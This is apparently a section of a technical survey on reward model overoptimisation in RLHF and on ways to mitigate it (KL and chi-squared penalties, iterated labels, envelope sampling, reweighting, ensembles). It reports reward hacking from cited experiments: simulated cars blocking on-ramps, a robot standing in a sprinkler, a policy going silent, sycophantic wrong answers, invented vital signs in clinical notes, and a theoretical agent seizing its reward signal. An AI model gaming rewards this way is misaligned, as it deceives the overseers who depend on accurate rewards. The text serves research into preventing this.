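Huang and colleagues object that guarantees for this kind of method assume a convex set of policies, meaning one that contains every weighted average of any two of its policies. A neural network of fixed size usually cannot exactly reproduce the average of two of its own possible output distributions. They prove that without convexity, DPO with a supervised loss has no single-policy guarantee and fails on the same construction that defeats DPO. The practical results still stand, since training data need not resemble a worst case, but developers should treat the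 supervised loss as a useful heuristic for language models.

### Long trajectories and the states a policy visits

In many tasks, a policy's actions affect which states it reaches later. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a penalty should then compare the states that two policies visit, not just the actions they take in each state. In their example, a learned policy controls a simulated insulin pump for diabetes patients. It gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step because its reward counts the cost of insulin. The two policies' actions look similar, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range.

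The chain rule for KL divergence qualifies this argument, because it implies that the total divergence over a whole trajectory also limits how much the visited states can differ. But the action penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues compare against is a weighted average over time steps, so it can stay small in a long episode while the total grows large. Penalising the total has the opposite drawback, because it also penalises thousands of small changes that don't affect the states reached.

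They derive their own penalty from the correlation $\rho$ between the learned and true rewards under the base policy. Let $\hat z$ and $z^*$ be the two rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under that policy. Then

$$\hat z = \rho\,z^* + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;u$$

where $u$ also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $z^*$. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, the average of $u$ under another policy is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives their theorem:

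$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z^*] \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat z] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state-action pair, with later steps weighted less. If the right side is positive, the new policy is better than the base policy.

In the three-response example, the correlation is 0.92. For the KL-penalised policy at $\beta = 1$, the theorem guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 0.096, and it actually improves by 0.111. We can use the guarantee here only because we know the true rewards, which we need to calculate $\rho$.

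Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments where optimising a flawed reward does harm. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars are rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles, and they learn to block the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic moving freely. In the pandemic simulation, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the flawed reward leaves out the political damage they cause. In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to it to be watered. The other two environments are the insulin pump and RLHF, and in RLHF a larger reward model stands in for the true reward.

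Nobody can directly calculate the divergence between the states the two policies visit, so the researchers trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and used its output to estimate the ratio between the two distributions. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and insulin figures in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
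|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as actions | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The insulin results support the argument about states most clearly, since the action penalty brought no improvement and the state penalty came close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, even the state penalties recovered little of the gain possible from training on the true reward, which reached −2.65. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by the true reward it produced, which developers could not do in practice, but they found that the χ² and state penalties worked over a wider range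 of strengths.

The distinction disappears for a language model that writes one response to a prompt, because the prompt is the only state, the whole response is the action, and training does not change the prompts. The choice between KL and χ² remains, but the table shows only a small advantage for χ² on RLHF compared with the variation between runs under the KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter for models trained over several turns of conversation or with tools, where earlier outputs affect later inputs. Kwa and colleagues note that their result also applies to a KL penalty on visited states, so heavy-tailed errors would remain a problem there.

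### When the base policy is only an imitation

The base policy is a model trained to imitate people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping a fine-tuned policy close to the base policy does not keep it close to how those people behave.

Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and an imitator $\pi_0$ takes it 1% of the time. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks excellent by this measure. A fine-tuned policy identical to the imitator has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the person, because it sometimes does what the person never does. Supervised training keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person} \,\|\, \pi_0)$ small, which makes the imitator likely to do what people do but only weakly discourages it from doing what they never do.

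How well $\pi_0$ imitates people affects reward error when the reward model's training data includes human writing, as it did in the work of Stiennon and colleagues. If all the comparisons were between samples from $\pi_0$, then $\pi_0$ would be the right reference for the KL penalty, even if it imitated people badly.

Cohen and colleagues also prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. The imitator gives every computable explanation of the person's behaviour a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that computes it, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person. No real computer can carry out this procedure exactly.

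For any program that predicts the person well, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and from then on follows a policy with nearly the highest possible reward. Both programs predict the same behaviour until the event, so no amount of data from before it can change their relative weights. If the extra instructions take $\Delta$ bits, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. A fine-tuned policy that switches when the event happens therefore has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about $\Delta \log 2$ nats over all the time that follows, or about 21 nats for 30 extra bits.

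The extra program must describe the event, the reward function, and a number that depends on the imitator's past predictions. If these have short descriptions, the switch adds little KL divergence, even if the person would never behave that way. More training data helps only by using up the simple new events. The researchers prove that this is very slow, since the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

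This is dangerous only if nearly maximal reward is bad, as it could be if an agent obtained it by taking control of its own reward signal. The agent must also be able to find such a strategy, and its KL budget must be large enough to allow the switch. Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of this result is that the imitator is unrealistic. They argue that a problem for such a careful reasoner should still worry us as real systems reason more carefully.

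To look for the same mechanism in a real model, the researchers fine-tuned a policy from Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The policy played a teacher talking to a student, played by the original Mixtral. A separate model rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They built the policy so that its total KL divergence over a 256-token episode could not exceed a set limit, either 10 or 20 nats.

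At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, the original model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little. At 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same behaviour but less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's transcripts to the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat policy's in 85%.

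The researchers also varied the length of the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed. Longer conversations had less divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A developer who watches only the average divergence per token could miss this.

The experiment shows that a brief divergence from the base policy can produce a lasting change in behaviour, but it doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not test the link between simplicity and maximising reward. The reward was also deliberately crude, and Mixtral had no supervised fine-tuning on good teaching to make long silences less likely.

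The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation of the person's behavior gives it. These probabilities can total less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, the true explanation is among the plausible ones, so the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any policy within $b$ nats of the imitator is then also within $b$ nats of the person.

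The drawback is that there may be no policy close to a very cautious imitator, so the agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting. These requests become rarer over time. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the method with a large language model, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards it. They are reluctant to recommend an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

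## Reducing the error with new labels, reweighting and uncertainty penalties

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward model's errors. Developers can reduce the errors by labelling new responses or by refitting the reward model with more weight on some of the old comparisons. They can also lower the score of any response on which several reward models disagree.

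### New labels from the current policy

In the three-response example, estimating the gap between A and C to within half a point takes about 11,000 pairs from the base policy, because C is rare. Optimisation makes C, the overrated response, more common. The optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ gives C a fifth of the time, so about 114 pairs from that policy are enough.

Iterated RLHF, in which developers label, refit and train in rounds as Stiennon and colleagues did, uses this effect.

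Casper and colleagues describe a dilemma in this loop. A reward model fitted only to old data is likely to be wrong about the current policy's responses, but if the data comes from the current policy, the reward model's errors influence which responses people judge. Features the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, so labels can correct those errors, while features it underrates disappear from the data. Errors can then build up, and they become hard to correct once the policy no longer produces varied responses.

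Suppose the reward model scores B, the good response, at −1 instead of 1. At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy gives B only 1.5% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the base policy, and A and B appear together in 2.9% of its pairs instead of 18%. Labels from this policy correct the error about six times more slowly than labels from the base policy would. If a policy always gives C, every pair compares C with itself, and new labels provide no information.

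Developers also have to decide how often to collect labels. Collecting them too often wastes some of the information in existing labels, but if developers wait too long, the policy reaches responses on which the reward model is unreliable. Casper and colleagues note that the second problem is difficult to notice without labelled test data from the region the policy is exploring. They suggest watching the KL divergence or the disagreement among several reward models, and they consider both problems solvable within RLHF.

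Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of the loop. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the labels, a policy with 410 million parameters, and learned reward models that started from language models with 70 or 160 million parameters. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL coefficient (0.0001). They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

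Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. But most configurations gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

The researchers compared fitting each reward model to only the newest comparisons, to a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and to everything collected so far. Using everything worked much better than the other two. One likely reason is that the old comparisons still contain responses the policy has stopped giving, such as B in the case above. Another is the amount of data, since by the fourth round this option had four times as many comparisons as the others. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so the amount could matter a great deal. None of the three options collects the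 same total number of labels from the base policy alone, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the labels being new.

Wolf and colleagues also varied which policy each round started from. Restarting from the base policy was robust, though it limited how far optimisation could go. Policies continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

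The three-response example suggests a reason. After a first round with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives B about once for every five million times it gives C. PPO learns only from responses that the policy samples, so correcting the reward model cannot make the policy prefer B until the policy samples B. A policy restarted from $\pi_0$ gives B in a tenth of its samples.

### Choosing which responses to label

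Labelling several rounds of responses is expensive when the labels come from experts such as physicians. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers a cheaper procedure. Developers start with a flawed learned reward $\hat r$, such as a language model that grades responses by a written rubric. Experts score a small number of responses, and the developers use these scores to produce a corrected reward $\tilde r$ before optimising the base policy. The paper examines which responses the experts should score.

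Let $q$ be the distribution from which developers draw these responses, and let $e = \tilde r - r^*$ be the error that remains after the correction. As before, $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the optimal policy for the true reward. The policies

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{\text{true}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{t\,e(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

form a path from $\pi_{\text{true}}$, at $t = 0$, to the optimal policy for the corrected reward, at $t = 1$. The regret on the penalised objective is exactly

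$$\frac{1}{\beta}\int_0^1 t\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(e)\,dt$$

If no policy on the path gives any response more than $K$ times as often as $q$ does, then each of these variances is at most $K\,\mathrm{Var}_q(e)$. The integral of $t$ from 0 to 1 is one half, which gives the theorem that Dandapanthula and colleagues prove:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\Big(\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{q(y)}\Big)\,\mathrm{Var}_q(e)$$

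A small error on the labelled responses therefore guarantees a small regret only if $q$ covers the whole path. In the three-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, the base policy is a poor choice of $q$ because, if the labels miss C, the path ends at a policy that gives C 198 times as often as the base policy does. If $q$ instead gives each response a third of the time, no policy can give any response more than 3 times as often as $q$ does.

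Nobody knows the path in advance, because it depends on the true reward. The researchers assume that the true and corrected rewards both lie within a certain distance of $\hat r$. For each response, they find the highest probability it gets from any policy that is optimal for a reward within that distance. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives the envelope distribution, which has the smallest worst-case coverage factor of any $q$.

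The envelope has a simple formula. If $p$ is a response's probability under the optimal policy for $\hat r$, its envelope probability is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\exp(-\sigma(p)/\beta)}, \qquad \sigma(p) = \min\!\left(\frac{M}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}},\; S\right)$$

where $M$ and $S$ are the largest standard deviation and the largest range allowed for the difference from $\hat r$. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, the smallest values that allow for the actual error on C are $M \approx 1.6$ and $S = 4$. The envelope then gives A, B and C almost exactly a third of the time each, so an expert would see C after about three draws on average, compared with 1,000 from the base policy.

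Dandapanthula and colleagues also analyse a simplified case with one good response and $K$ equally rare bad ones, all overrated. The base policy gives a bad response with total probability $\varepsilon$, and each label corrects the score of only one response. Envelope sampling needs on the order of $K \log K$ labels, and no other choice of $q$ needs substantially fewer. Sampling from the base policy takes about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many.

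Their experiment on flattery matches this prediction. A Qwen3.8-27B model answered 58 trivia questions after a user stated a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. Each question had only two possible answers, so the researchers could calculate each optimal policy exactly.

| | Base-policy samples | Envelope samples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers after 256 labels | Over 33% | 2.1% |
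| Draws needed to see all 116 answers | Over 14,000 | 450 |

The model originally gave the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, and optimising it against the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7%.

A second experiment used full-length text. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger model judged how complete the notes were. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, including ones Qwen3-4B had made up. GPT-5.6 Terra stood in for a physician and scored eight notes, and another model used those scores to rewrite the judge's rubric. Before fine-tuning, 1.6% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs. After fine-tuning, 19.8% did when the eight scored notes came from the base policy, and 1.0% did when they came from the envelope. The average quality score, 0.651 before fine-tuning, fell to 0.563 when the scored notes came from the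 base policy. It was 0.658 when they came from the envelope, so envelope sampling prevented the harm, but fine-tuning still brought almost no gain in quality.

For long responses, the envelope may differ little from the policy optimised against $\hat r$, because the formula multiplies the probabilities of all responses much rarer than $e^{-S/\beta}$ by nearly the same factor. A 300-token response averaging 0.3 nats per token has a probability of $e^{-90}$, so the reweighting has an effect only if $S/\beta$ is around 90 or more. If $S/\beta$ is smaller, the method amounts to training a temporary policy against the flawed reward, labelling its responses, and starting again from $\pi_0$.

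That simpler procedure can miss errors when the reward model overrates several bad responses by different amounts. Suppose two such responses are equally rare under the base policy, and the reward model scores them 3 and 2. At $\beta = 0.1$, the temporary policy produces the first response about 22,000 times as often as the second. Labels would correct the first error but leave the second for the next policy to exploit. In a separate comparison, Dandapanthula and colleagues found that such cases require the envelope's reweighting.

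The guarantee depends on the assumed distance between the rewards, and the researchers acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this distance. An error larger than $S$ allows could occur on a response that the envelope rarely includes.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to fit the reward model to the current policy's responses without collecting any new labels. They call their method off-policy corrected reward modelling. It gives each old comparison an importance weight, much as the χ² bound weighted each response by $\pi/\pi_0$. For a comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the weight is

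$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}$$

The probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ are the same under both policies, so they cancel. The weighted loss averaged over the base policy's pairs therefore equals the ordinary loss averaged over pairs from $\pi$. With unlimited data, minimising it gives the best available parameters for the current policy. In the one-feature example, the fitted coefficient would move from 0.89 to −0.44, the best value for the policy that gives C half the time.

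With limited data, the weights can make the estimate extremely noisy. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of comparisons divided by the average squared weight. For the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$, the average squared weight is about 1,670, so 65,000 comparisons have an effective sample size of about 39. For a policy 18 nats from the base on a single prompt, the average squared weight is at least $e^{36}$, or about $4 \times 10^{15}$. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error has the same weakness because it is proportional to the largest possible weight.

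In their language model experiments, the researchers therefore used a much flatter weight,

$$\left(\frac{P_\pi}{0.9\,P_{\pi_0} + 0.1\,P_\pi}\right)^{0.001}$$

where $P_\pi$ and $P_{\pi_0}$ are the probabilities of the pair under the two policies. This weight can never exceed $10^{0.001}$, or about 1.002. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less likely still has a weight of 0.90. They describe the exponent as roughly averaging the ratios over the tokens, but for a response of 106 tokens an average would need an exponent near 0.01.

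After every 100,000 responses, the researchers calculate the weights, refit the reward model and continue with PPO. They also make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty, because they expect the refitted reward model to be most accurate near that policy. Finally, they reset PPO's value function, which predicts the average reward.

On the Reddit summaries, with a gold reward model as judge, the fine-tuned Pythia 1B policy beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.7 points. The improvement was larger for Pythia 2.8B, from 47.3% to 75.4%, and smaller on short chatbot instructions, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B went from 66.1% to 69.5%. These two comparisons used one seed each. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, the method raised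 the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The method clearly worked in these experiments, but the weights may have contributed little to its success. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of the other changes separately, again with Pythia 1B and one seed.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
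| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference while still training the policy against the original, uncorrected reward model raised the win rate by 7.9 points, about two-thirds of the full method's 12.1-point improvement.

The remaining 4.2 points could come from the weights, but refitting the reward model may help even without them. Refitting can produce a model with partly different errors, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first model may not be able to exploit the second. The experiment lacks a control run that refits the reward model with every weight equal to 1.

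The researchers tried different exponents. Without the mixing in the denominator, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, all higher than PPO's 64.4%. There is no sign that stronger weights help more, but this is weak evidence against the weights, because a larger exponent adds noise as well as reducing bias, and each figure comes from a single run.

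Whatever the exponent, reweighting cannot help if C never appears in the old comparisons, because there are no examples of C to reweight. The method also needs the probability of each response under the policy that produced it, so it does not apply directly to mixed data such as Stiennon and colleagues', which includes human writing.

### Moving the reference policy

Moving the KL reference accounted for most of the improvement, but with exact optimisation it would do nothing that a smaller $\beta$ could not. By the same calculation that linked the penalty to early stopping, moving the reference each round for $T$ rounds with the same reward model gives the optimal policy for a fixed reference and a coefficient of $\beta/T$. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the policy produces C 1.7% of the time after one round and 74% of the time after three, when its true reward is −0.56.

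Ackermann and colleagues checked whether ordinary PPO with a weaker penalty could match their method. A smaller $\beta$ improved the gold score, but not to the level of the full method. In the earlier experiment on gradient regularisation, resetting the reference also worked better than weakening the penalty. Real training must therefore differ from the exact calculation.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, offer an explanation based on how easily optimisation finds good responses. They define a policy's response coverage as

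$$\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of highest-scoring responses to prompt $x$. This is the average number of samples needed to see one of those responses, so a lower number is better. Despite the similar name, it is a different quantity from the coverage coefficient, which measures how well the reward model's data covers a policy.

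They prove that a basic policy gradient method can fail badly even when it starts with good coverage. In their construction, the base policy needs at most six samples on average to find the best response. During training, the average reward rises while the best response becomes exponentially rare, and the policy then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens even with exact gradients. A KL penalty to the base policy doesn't prevent this failure, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy is also too weak to keep the best response common.

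Resetting the reference allows developers to use a strong penalty in each round, so that each round is a small and easy problem, while the improvements add up. If training solves every round accurately enough, the shortfall from the highest possible average reward after $T$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\beta \log(2\,C_{\text{base}})}{T}$$

where $C_{\text{base}}$ is the base policy's response coverage. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives the best responses at least half as often as the base policy does. The researchers show that a simplified PPO meets the accuracy condition in a reasonable number of steps, assuming that the policy and the reward are both built from the same fixed features.

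The theorem takes the reward as given. If the reward comes from a flawed reward model, the "best" response is the one with the highest learned reward, which is C in the three-response example. C's response coverage is 1,000, so with $\beta = 1$ the guarantee puts the learned reward within $7.6/T$ of its maximum. Resets would then help training reliably reach C, the worst response. Resets make optimisation more effective, but this raises the true reward only while the reward model remains accurate on the responses the policy moves towards.

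The case for resets is stronger if developers correct the reward model between rounds. The final policy then depends on the sum of the different rounds' rewards instead of $T$ times one reward. Suppose the first round at $\beta = 1$ uses the flawed scores and the second uses the true ones. The policy then gives C 0.5% of the time and has a true reward of 0.44, compared with 20% and 0.16 if both rounds use the flawed scores.

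### Penalising disagreement between reward models

Developers can also leave the data alone, fit several reward models to it and use a cautious score where the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two such scores for an ensemble of $k$ reward models:

$$\hat r_{\min}(y) = \min_i \hat r_i(y), \qquad \hat r_{\text{var}}(y) = \bar r(y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(\hat r_i(y) - \bar r(y)\big)^2$$

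Here $\bar r$ is the average score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both scores are practical forms of pessimism, although either can exceed the true reward.

Suppose five reward models all give B its correct score of 1. Four of them score C at 3, and the fifth scores it correctly at −1. The average score for C is 2.2, so a policy that maximises the average still chooses C. The variance of C's scores is 2.56, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ its penalised score is 0.92, just below B's score of 1. C's minimum score is −1, which is also below B's.

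Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. A seven-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of these to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-$n$ selection with up to 12,500 responses, neither cautious score led to overoptimisation. Final performance was about 30% better than with single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% better when they were noisy. The plain average still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

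For PPO, the ensemble's cautious scores reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. The ensemble still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

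The minimum protects against an overrated response only if at least one member of the ensemble does not overrate it. If all five models overrate C with a score of 3, the minimum is 3 and the variance is zero, so neither reveals the error.

Errors that the models partly share also weaken the protection. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally worthless rare responses, the highest score from a single reward model averaged about 3.2, all of it error. Using the lowest of five models' scores for each response reduces this average to 0.75 if the models' errors are independent, but only to 1.9 if half the variance of each model's error is common to all five.

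Reward models trained on the same comparisons can easily share errors, such as a preference for length. Coste and colleagues also trained their reward models from the same pretrained model, which tends to reduce disagreement among them. *Helping or Herding?* concluded that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but do not eliminate it.

Wolf and colleagues combined this approach with repeated labelling by building ensembles from the reward models of successive rounds. They tried taking the average score, taking the minimum score, and averaging the models' parameters, which leaves only one model to run. These reward models were trained on responses from different policies, so their errors might overlap less. But the large gains they emphasise came from pooling the comparisons.

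### Costs and undetected errors

The methods differ in which causes of error they address. The table leaves out resetting the reference because that changes the optimisation without making the reward model more accurate.

| Method | Main cost | Cause of error it addresses | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels each round | Human labelling, and a new reward model and training run each time | Too few comparisons of the current policy's responses | Good responses that the policy has stopped giving |
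| Envelope sampling | Expert labels, and usually a temporary policy to sample from | Too few labels on responses that optimisation may favour | Errors larger than the assumed limits |
| Reweighting | Refitting the reward model at each stage | A reward model that cannot fit all responses at once | Errors on responses absent from the old data |
| Minimum or variance penalty | Fitting and running several reward models | Optimisation towards responses that only some models overrate | Errors that all the models share |

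New labels can also help when a reward model is too limited to represent the true reward, because developers can refit it to the responses the current policy produces. The refitted model may be less accurate on responses from earlier policies. An ensemble of such limited models offers less protection, since they may all be inaccurate on the same responses.

Reweighting takes comparatively little extra time. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, it increased the total running time from 549 to 653 minutes, or 19%. An ensemble of five reward models scores every response five times, but the models can be much smaller than the policy, as most of those used by Coste and colleagues were.

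Reweighting and ensembles add no human judgements, so they can't reveal errors that the existing comparisons don't expose. Developers still need people to judge some of the final policy's responses to find out whether these methods have worked. Those judgements have limits too. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment, labellers preferred copied sentences no matter how recently the policy had produced them.
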